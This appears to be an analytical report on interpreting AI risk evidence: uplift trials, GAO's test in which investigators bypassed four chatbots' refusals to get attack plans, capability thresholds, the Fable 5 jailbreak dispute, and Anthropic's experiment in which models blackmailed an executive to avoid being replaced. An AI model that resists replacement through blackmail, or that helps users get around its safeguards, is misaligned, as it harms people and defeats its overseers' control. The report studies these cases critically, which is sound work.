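After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are. They estimated that novices with AI models would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any improvement was 85.5%. This is moderate evidence that the AI models helped, though an analysis chosen after seeing the results deserves less trust than one registered beforehand.

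The estimate of 1.4 applies to one task. For completing all three core tasks, the same Bayesian model estimated an uplift of only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the one-task estimate across the three tasks would instead give nearly 2.9.

People with models also got further when they didn't finish. More of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. That could matter outside the study, where a determined person has more than eight weeks. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences.

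### How each side can quote the trial

The paper's main conclusion is that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a "modest performance benefit". A legislator who opposes new biosecurity rules could accurately quote only the first half, and one who supports them could accurately quote only the second, but each would leave out a relevant finding.

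It would be a clear misreading to say "Scientists showed that AI doesn't help people make viruses", because failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there isn't one. It would also be a misreading to say "AI makes a novice 40% more likely to build a bioweapon", because the figure is a rough average over separate, harmless tasks. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

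The trial also tested models from mid-2025. Its newest widely used model family was GPT-5, which came out partway through the trial, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. A claim in late 2026 that "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" therefore needs newer evidence. Better models and more experienced users would probably increase the uplift compared with using the internet without AI. The baseline is also changing, because most people's ordinary tools now include a chatbot. A new model's uplift compared with last year's free model could be small even if both are very useful.

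The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, according to the paper, and the blinded assessment and advance registration make it harder for anyone's preferences to affect the result.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a very different kind of test in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that investigators got information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that could help someone plan an attack.

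GAO chose the platforms for their popularity and randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that investigators ran the experiment once per platform. On all four platforms, investigators encountered refusals or other safeguards, which they then bypassed. Each platform produced attack plans in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and did not disclose which platform produced which results.

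This safeguard test showed that people outside the companies could get past the protections on all four platforms. If their chance of success had been only 50% on each platform, they would have had a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding on all four, so a low overall success rate is unlikely. One run per platform is very little evidence of how the four compare.

GAO acknowledged many of the limits. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, the agency assessed whether the information could assist planning, not whether an attack would succeed, and it didn't test every instruction. The plans were "largely viable" but contained errors, such as inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match the intended event. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators also used outside sources and their own experience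 to assemble the plans.

GAO's test had no group of investigators who worked with search engines alone, so readers can't tell how much the chatbots added. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten investigators had used chatbots and eight had produced a viable plan. U would be only 1.14 if seven of ten had managed it with search engines, but 8 if one of ten had, and GAO's findings are compatible with either value.

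### The companies' objections and GAO's replies

Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline and therefore no measure of uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope. It agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons between platforms.

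Anthropic was right that the test didn't measure uplift, but for the same reason the test can't show that there was no uplift. Anthropic's objection also doesn't undermine the finding about safeguards. In a letter described in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, the company didn't deny that persistent testers can obtain harmful answers if they lie about why they are asking.

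OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. GAO's reply addresses whether ChatGPT helped at all, but not how much of the plan came from it, which readers need to know to judge uplift.

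OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 earlier responses, and said that the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. The report includes no outside verification of this claim. According to FedScoop, OpenAI judged that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, they made up less than 1%, and it would be accurate both for OpenAI to say that more than 99% of the responses followed its policies and for GAO to say that the safeguards had failed. The failures matter more when the request is for a dangerous plan, because an attacker can ignore the refusals and keep the few useful answers.

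Google and SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, also said that they had improved their products since the test. SpaceXAI added that the paid American accounts GAO used are lower risk than free or foreign ones, so its moderation may treat other users more strictly. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. A suspension that late would not keep a plan from an attacker, though it might still help the police if the company reported it.

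### From the report to the Senate and the headlines

Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee from January 2027 and plans early hearings on AI. Her statement on the day of the release and some headlines went further than GAO's detailed findings, but several of the strongest claims came from GAO itself. CBS News quotes the report at length, so readers can compare the wording.

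| Claim | Who made it | What the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that "could have taken weeks or months" took hours | GAO | The plans took hours. GAO didn't time anyone working without a chatbot. |
| The platforms produced attacks that "would cause harm" | GAO | Experts found the plans largely viable, but success would depend on other circumstances. |
| Misuse is "a growing risk" | GAO | One round of tests can't establish that a risk is growing. |
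| In under 12 hours, a terrorist can get "a concrete playbook" | Hassan | GAO investigators obtained the information in that time, but assembled the plans partly from other sources. |
| An AI-assisted attack is a question of "when — not if" unless Congress acts | Hassan | The test didn't estimate how many people would try or succeed. |
| Platforms planned an attack "when asked to" | CBS News headline | The platforms refused requests until investigators bypassed their safeguards. |

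Hassan's "playbook" sentence is only a little stronger than GAO's summary. It omits GAO's warning that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and it replaces professional investigators with "a terrorist", who might be more or less skilled. ABC News quotes another of her remarks, that the same information "could be deadly" in the hands of someone who intends an attack, and this one follows the evidence closely.

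She also said the threat was "no longer theoretical". GAO's scenarios were hypothetical, but ABC News mentions real cases in Florida and Canada in which, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan shootings. Those cases support her claim better than the test does, although they don't establish whether the gunmen would have managed without AI. The "when — not if" forecast is hers alone. Inferring a probable attack from a successful bypass means moving from capability to risk, which requires knowing how many people will try and what else could stop them.

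Strong claims about AI and terrorism also circulated in Congress before GAO's results. In March 2026, Representative August Pfluger wrote in a letter to GAO (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that generative AI lets extremists produce tailored propaganda cheaply, "significantly lowering barriers" to radicalization. GAO's test can neither confirm nor refute this uplift claim, because the investigators tested attack planning, not recruitment.

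The headlines varied a good deal. IBTimes UK's was among the most careful, since it described the chatbots as helping to plan attacks "Despite Initial Safety Refusals". *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) shortened "largely viable" to "viable", but the line below the headline made clear that investigators had developed the plans after the guardrails failed. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) did much the same. Someone who saw only the headline could think that AI systems had planned attacks without much human effort.

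Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* accurately said that the chatbots had "helped plan" attacks in a federal test. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* made the investigation sound like an official pass-or-fail exam. The safeguards did fail to stop the investigators, but GAO was studying how someone could misuse the platforms, not certifying them. The CBS News headline was the least accurate of these because "when asked to" leaves out the refusals, which the article explains.

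### When the overstatement is in the report itself

GAO's claim about speed matters most for policy because it is a claim about uplift. The agency wrote that the details weren't novel and that many were available on the internet, so its case that AI added danger depends largely on the time saved. It also said that the platforms could suggest ideas that basic research might not readily surface. "Weeks or months" may be a reasonable judgement by experienced investigators, but the test didn't measure a speed advantage, and GAO told Anthropic that doing so was out of scope.

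The shorter versions of the report's findings also use stronger wording. In the passage that CBS News quotes from the report, the plans "could have taken weeks or months". In the "Fast Facts" at the top of GAO's summary page, the platforms produced plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", without the "could". The longer findings describe "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", which becomes "verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm" in the Fast Facts. A busy legislator is most likely to read the shortest version, which has the strongest claims and the fewest limits.

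Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, also went beyond the results in some of his remarks. He told a GAO interviewer that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies", and the bypassed safeguards support that claim. But he also called current AI "a step before" Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, although the test did not examine AI systems acting on their own.

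A senator who repeated that AI had cut months of planning to hours would therefore be reading GAO correctly, but the report makes that claim without a measurement to support it. To notice this, her staff would have to ask what GAO had compared the chatbots with, and they would find the answer more easily in the agency's reply to Anthropic than in its summary.

The answer affects what Congress can expect from stronger safeguards, which Hassan wants companies to have in place before they release models. If people can assemble equally good plans with a search engine in a few days, even safeguards that never failed would delay a determined attacker by only that long. If most people would need months, or would give up, the same safeguards could prevent attacks. GAO could test this by giving a second group of investigators the same scenarios but no chatbot.

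## Reading threshold levels and "cannot rule out"

Developers often have to choose safeguards before anyone has run the kind of comparison that GAO left out, so their safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds. An official may read that a model is "High" or "Critical", or that its developer "cannot rule out" one of these levels. Each company defines its own levels, so they don't form a shared scale of danger, and most of the definitions describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm.

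### What the companies' labels mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

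The consequences of reaching High depend on the category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, explains that High in biology or cybersecurity triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse, while High in self-improvement triggers only security controls. A minister who hears that a model "is High" therefore needs to ask which category is meant. The analysis also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model reaching Critical.

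Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different labels:

| Label | What it marks | What a reader may take it for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | A capability that could make known routes to severe harm easier | A high probability of harm |
| OpenAI: Critical | A capability that could open new routes to severe harm | An emergency already under way |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | The lowest grade of danger |
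| Anthropic: CB-2 | Significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage | Twice the danger of CB-1 |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 | A package of safeguards | A grade for the model |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | Any of the main thresholds in its framework | The equivalent of OpenAI's Critical |

ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security against theft and filters on questions about weapons, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now relies mainly on risk reports to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. It still uses the term "ASL-3", but mostly as a name for the protections first applied to Opus 4.

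Google DeepMind defines its levels as points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. It also sets "alert thresholds" for its tests, which it expects a model to cross before reaching a level. A report that a model has crossed an alert threshold means the company needs to look more closely.

OpenAI's High threshold in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 are quite close despite their different names, since both concern known weapons and people with a basic technical background. Some of Google's Critical Capability Levels are nearer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical, even though they share the word "critical". Similar definitions can also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with the tools available in 2021, so a model could reach High without helping anyone more than last year's chatbots did.

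### From grades of risk to levels of capability

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, graded each model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, once before safeguards and once after. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was High or lower. The 2025 version dropped Low and Medium and used High and Critical to grade capability alone.

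Suppose a model could help novices make a known weapon, but its filters stop nearly all such requests. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI might have graded it High before safeguards and Medium after them, and published "Medium" as the grade that decided its release. Under the 2025 rules, the same model with the same filters would be classified as High capability. A legislative aide who compared the two reports could easily conclude that OpenAI's models had become more dangerous.

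Under its current rules, OpenAI may release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. An aide who remembers the old scale could also think that such a release breaks OpenAI's rules. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the top of the old scale as a point where the developer should stop training and ideally return to an earlier version.

An advantage of the newer labels is that testers can measure a capability fairly directly, whereas a grade after safeguards depends partly on a guess about how well the safeguards will hold. But the change also removed information. Mowshowitz valued Low and Medium for showing differences between models, though he accepted that they may have had no practical function. For example, OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the 2025 version, that neither model reached High in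 any category. The two-level scale cannot show whether they fell just short or far below.

### What "cannot rule out" reports

When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability, its evidence is too weak to show that the model lacks it. Ruling out a capability takes a lot of evidence, because a model that fails a test may still have the capability.

Suppose a model fails a task in all ten attempts. If its true success rate were 26%, it would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the testers could not exclude a rate of one in four. After 100 failures in a row, they could exclude anything above about 3%. Even a 3% success rate might not be reassuring if an attacker could try hundreds of times.

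If a test is so easy that a model solves every task, evaluators learn only that the model's limit lies somewhere beyond the hardest task, and more attempts won't help them locate it.

The developer then has to choose safeguards without knowing whether the model has the capability. Suppose stricter controls cost £5 million, and releasing a model with the capability but without the controls would cause £100 million of expected harm. The controls would be worth their cost if the probability that the model has the capability were above 5%. A developer could therefore sensibly treat a model as Critical while believing that it probably isn't. Anthropic similarly applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The company had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out.

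In politics, "cannot rule out" is often a hint. When a finance minister "cannot rule out" a tax rise, many listeners expect one, while a police spokesman who "cannot rule out" foul play may only be avoiding a commitment. An official could therefore read the developer's sentence as a disguised yes or as a routine disclaimer. The phrase alone is consistent with a probability of 5% or 80%. The evidence behind it is a better guide, so officials could usefully ask which result would have let the developer exclude the capability, and when it expects to have that result.

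### GPT-6 Astra from August to September

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

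OpenAI based its statement on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. It had not finished assessing the model, but it immediately tightened security, monitored Astra's actions during training and testing, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

The trade press reported the uncertainty fairly well. SiliconANGLE kept the doubt in its headline, *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026), and Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, explained that OpenAI "could not rule out that level". Both were less careful about what the levels measure. SiliconANGLE called the framework a rating system for AI risks, which fits the 2023 version better. Tarre wrote that earlier models were at the High threshold for "cyber risks", where OpenAI had written "cyber capabilities".

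OpenAI also changed its own wording. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. "May meet" suggests evidence in favour of the capability, while "cannot rule out" requires only a lack of evidence against it. Strong early test results justified the newer phrase. But journalists and officials are unlikely to distinguish the two phrases if a developer treats them as equivalent.

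On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

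This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, much stronger than a benchmark score alone, but it is less clear whether it satisfies the exact wording. OpenAI's summary of its finding matches the first condition, which refers to "many" well-defended systems, but the expert tests described in the post covered one browser and one operating system. Going from these results to "Critical" therefore took some judgement.

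In the same post, OpenAI separately said it believed its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% would still have to get past further filters. A reader who doubts these protections are enough can reject the claim about risk and still accept the one about capability.

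On 4 September, Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, confused capability with risk. It wrote in *Preparing for Impact* (2026) that OpenAI had placed Astra at the "highest cybersecurity risk level". ThaiCERT went on to describe the capability correctly, and its advice that organisations prepare for AI-driven attacks was sensible. But someone who read only the first sentence could conclude that OpenAI was about to release a model it considered extremely risky, when the company had claimed that the remaining risk was acceptable.

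### Why the US government suspended Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government acted on a finding about safeguards rather than a threshold. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners could use, but it has much stronger safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of those safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. The next day, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

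Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter containing the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The next day, White House adviser David Sacks described the finding as a jailbreak (a way of bypassing a model's safeguards) of the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was plainly serious.

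According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had shown something narrower. They got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration. If this account is right, the researchers found a gap in Fable's safeguards but no uplift over tools people already had.

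Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Her opinion carries some weight, but Anthropic had given her the report, and she was the only outside expert known to have seen it. A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to the entertainment site We Got This Covered. The agency may have confirmed only that the bypass worked, which Anthropic didn't deny. Its verification would support Sacks's account only if it also confirmed that the bypass gave access to capabilities unique to Mythos.

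Officials also seem to have judged the bypass by the capability of the model behind it. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. By this reasoning, a gap in Fable's safeguards is serious even if a weaker model would give the same answer. The reasoning would be correct for a universal jailbreak, Anthropic's term for one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable. A narrow bypass gives access to only a small part of what the model can do.

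The officials may still have had good reason to worry. If researchers got around the safeguards within days of the release, others might soon find a more dangerous way. Someone who argued for suspension on that ground would be reading the test correctly but disagreeing with Anthropic about how much caution the finding called for. Even Mowshowitz, who concluded that there had been no jailbreak, wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when the government asked.

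The test may also not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware cited a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had had access to Mythos. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* complained that the company's unwillingness to address the concerns had damaged trust, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. The case is therefore good evidence that a single finding can lead to drastic action, but weaker evidence that officials misunderstood the finding.

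Part of the dispute was about the word "jailbreak". According to a Politico report summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Amazon's finding was different from a broader jailbreak and argued that the government had misunderstood it. The industry had no agreed way to grade such findings. Anthropic later proposed scoring them on how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many different attacks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy the technique is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, however well the bypass worked.

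The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access had returned. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless programming requests, so it inconveniences users to guard against something that, by Anthropic's account, weaker models would do anyway.

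### The worst case for swine flu

British officials faced a similar problem of wording when swine flu arrived in 2009. In July, the government told the health service to plan for a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths. The figure assumed that 30% of a population of about 62 million would fall ill and that 0.35% of those would die:

62,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0035 ≈ 65,000

If 5% fell ill and 0.1% of them died, the toll would be 3,100. The 65,000 figure dominated the headlines and was easy to mistake for a forecast. By 18 March 2010, 457 people in the UK were known to have died, according to StrategicRisk's *An official inquiry finds that the UK was well prepared*. As a forecast, 65,000 would have been about 140 times too high. It could still have been a reasonable planning figure in July, and the government reduced it to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as it learned more about the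 virus.

A reasonable worst case and "cannot rule out" both describe what to prepare for, not what will probably happen. The worst case also combines several pessimistic assumptions, so it is less likely than any one of them. Britain's general plan for a flu pandemic had a worst case of 750,000 deaths. A later planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) used the same total and a death rate of 2.5% among people with symptoms, which implies 30 million people ill. The document warned that combining its figures "can be misleading" because illness and death rates were unlikely to both be so high, but it kept the total as a guide for planning.

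Dame Deirdre Hine, a physician, reviewed the response for the government. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine (2010) proposed that the Government Chief Scientific Adviser convene a working group to review how the government calculated its planning scenarios. She declined to recommend a correct figure for the worst case herself. According to the official summary, *Publication of independent review into the response to the 2009 swine flu* (2011), the review made 28 recommendations, including some on handling scientific advice and communicating with the public.

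The problem persisted after her review. NHS Providers (2024) reports that the Covid-19 inquiry recommended moving away from relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. A single scenario can mislead even if everyone understands that it isn't a forecast, because planners may prepare for that case and neglect others.

### Alarm and habituation

Precautionary labels may alarm officials into overreacting. The suspension of Fable is the best evidence for this, although the government's motives are uncertain. Herrera and Nolan point out that Anthropic had repeatedly said Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. An official who had heard this for two months could be expected to react strongly to news of a gap in such a model's safeguards. But a frightening worst case does not always lead a government to overreact. Hine judged the British response to swine flu "proportionate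 and effective".

The opposite worry is that officials will stop paying attention if models keep crossing thresholds and nothing visible happens. In April 2025, OpenAI's newest models were below High in every category. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and by September it had one at Critical. It strengthened its safeguards too, but much of this work happened inside the company, so outsiders mostly saw one release after another. If no disaster follows, they can't easily tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger was smaller than the label implied.

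Precautionary labels also produce many apparent false alarms, even when developers use them properly. With the invented figures from earlier, a developer should add controls whenever the chance that a model has the capability is above 5%. If it did so for 20 models with a 10% chance each, about 18 would lack the capability. All 20 decisions would have been right, but an official who had seen 18 apparent false alarms might reasonably pay less attention to the next warning.

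Britain's experience after 2009 suggests that this can happen, though the evidence is thin. In April 2020, Hine told the BBC that the country had been "complacent" about pandemics even though, as she understood it, they had continually been at the top of the government's risk register. But Research Professional News' *Country was too slow to act* quotes her as saying she had "no real insight" into the reasons, and she mentioned pressure on public finances as a possible one. According to NHS Providers, the Covid-19 inquiry found that planners had relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic flu, which is a different failure from ignoring a warning. Neither account isolates the effect of repetition. To do that for AI, researchers would have to compare how officials respond to the first "cannot rule out" statement with how they respond to later ones.

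## Reading reports of deception, scheming and rogue behaviour

Thresholds such as High and Critical concern what a model can do, while propensity tests check whether it does harmful things without being asked. Researchers often report the results of propensity tests in words normally used for people, saying that a model has "deceived" its developer, "schemed" to stay in operation or "gone rogue". These words are accusations in everyday English, and some officials have repeated them as such, while others have dismissed the research as a stunt.

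### What researchers mean by the words

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) review and criticise how researchers define and test for deception, scheming and rogue behaviour. They work in the field themselves, at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

| Word | Everyday sense | Working sense in research |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Lying on purpose, usually for gain | Misleading another with false information while keeping an accurate picture of the truth |
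| Scheming | Plotting in secret, usually with malice | "Covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals" |

"Misaligned" goals differ from what people want. They may break a law, or researchers may consider them undesirable. Neither definition requires malice, but both exclude honest mistakes. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a treaty by mistake misleads its user without deceiving anyone. To show deception, testers would need evidence that the model could produce the right date, such as a correct answer when they asked in a neutral setting.

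Researchers use "scheming" inconsistently. Summerfield and colleagues found that some use it when a model follows instructions to do harm. Others reserve it for harm in pursuit of a goal that the prompt only hints at, or for harm without any prompting or incentive. An official who reads that a model "is capable of scheming" would therefore need to ask who supplied the goal, because the phrase could mean only that the model plays a schemer on request.

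### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

To build a propensity test, evaluators write a scenario in which a harmful act would be useful, leave the model free to choose, and run the scenario many times. As a control, they should also run a version in which the act would not be useful.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes the best-known test of this kind. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that handled email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. Its instructions were to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that day with a system that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

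Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic then removed parts of the scenario:

| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 0% |
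| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96 of 100 runs, which gives a narrow 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 99%. But the interval covers only reruns of the same scenario. Removing the conflicting goal lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 80% to about zero, a change far larger than any such margin. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 in the full scenario not to use personal affairs as leverage, its rate fell from 96% to 37%.

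Anthropic had built the scenario to produce blackmail. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models, and they ruled out the alternatives. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the rest of the board. Anthropic also warned that presenting the affair and the shutdown together might have prompted models to use everything in the story. It concluded that its research did not suggest models have "a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously".

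The blackmail rate is also harder to interpret because it varied with whether the model wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was real 107 times and that it was a test 324 times. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called tests. The overall rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on how often it blackmailed in the 69 runs where it gave no verdict. The difference between the two groups suggests that tests could understate misbehaviour in real use, though Anthropic cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

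### From a rate in a scenario to a rate in use

The frequency of blackmail in use depends on how often the model meets a situation like Alex's and on what it does the rest of the time:

rate in use = s × r + (1 − s) × q

Here s is the share of sessions that resemble the scenario, r is the blackmail rate in those sessions, and q is the rate in all others. Anthropic measured something like r.

To take invented numbers, suppose an email agent handles 100 million sessions a day and one in 10 million resembles the scenario. At a blackmail rate of 96%, those ten sessions would produce about ten blackmail attempts a day. If the agent also blackmailed people in one in a million ordinary sessions, there would be another 100 attempts a day. A control test of 100 runs could easily miss that lower rate, because finding no blackmail would exclude only rates above about 3%.

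Someone who read 96% as the rate in actual use would overstate it by a factor of nearly a million in this example. But even a tiny rate can produce many incidents if enough people use a model, and Anthropic expected the danger to grow as companies deployed agents more widely.

### How Washington read the experiment

The finding came up in Congress on 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). According to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, which relies on the video and other write-ups, Representative Neal Dunn asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, about the blackmail test and whether an AI might use his bank information against him. Clark told him not to worry, because the company publishes such research. Dunn answered that he was "not sure I feel a lot better".

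Dunn's question was fair. He cited the behaviour as something from a test and asked what it meant for him, which raises the question of how the test scenario relates to ordinary use. Clark's answer was weaker, because publishing a problem doesn't solve it. He could have said that no model blackmailed anyone in the control runs, and that the scenario also required the model to have access to private information and be able to send messages unsupervised.

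At the same hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a film clip and warned of a "rogue AI army". The experiment provides no evidence for such an army, but he wasn't misreading it, because he was describing a possible future.

Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board and is not an official, misread Anthropic's blackmail study. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, she claimed that every model had "burrowed into systems" it had no authority to enter. Anthropic had given the models the emails in the blackmail scenario, and Llama 4 Maverick didn't blackmail anyone until the researchers added to the prompt.

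David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, dismissed the study in the same article. He said that the researchers had needed more than 200 attempts at the prompt, that blackmail was "really the only logical result", and that the model was following instructions rather than scheming. He added that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

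Sacks was right that Anthropic had steered the scenario towards blackmail, although its post doesn't mention the figure of 200. The rest of his argument doesn't fit the results well. Anthropic tuned the prompts on Claude models, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed just as often. GPT-4o chose something else in 85% of runs, so blackmail wasn't the only possible response. No prompt told the models to blackmail, and it still happened in 37% of runs after an order not to, so the behaviour wasn't simply a matter of following instructions.

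He had also already accused Anthropic of frightening people to shape regulation in its favour, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. A company's possible motives are a good reason to check its results, and a government institute could rerun the experiment because Anthropic published its code.

Anthropic's wording made both the alarm and the dismissal more likely. It defined "agentic misalignment" as models that "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", although counting emails can't show what a model intended. Researchers have begun to study whether such phrasing changes what people think of AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes Anthropic's post among its materials.

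### "Scheming behavior" in a Senate bill

On 29 September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would turn the research term "scheming" into a legal one. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include "scheming behavior".

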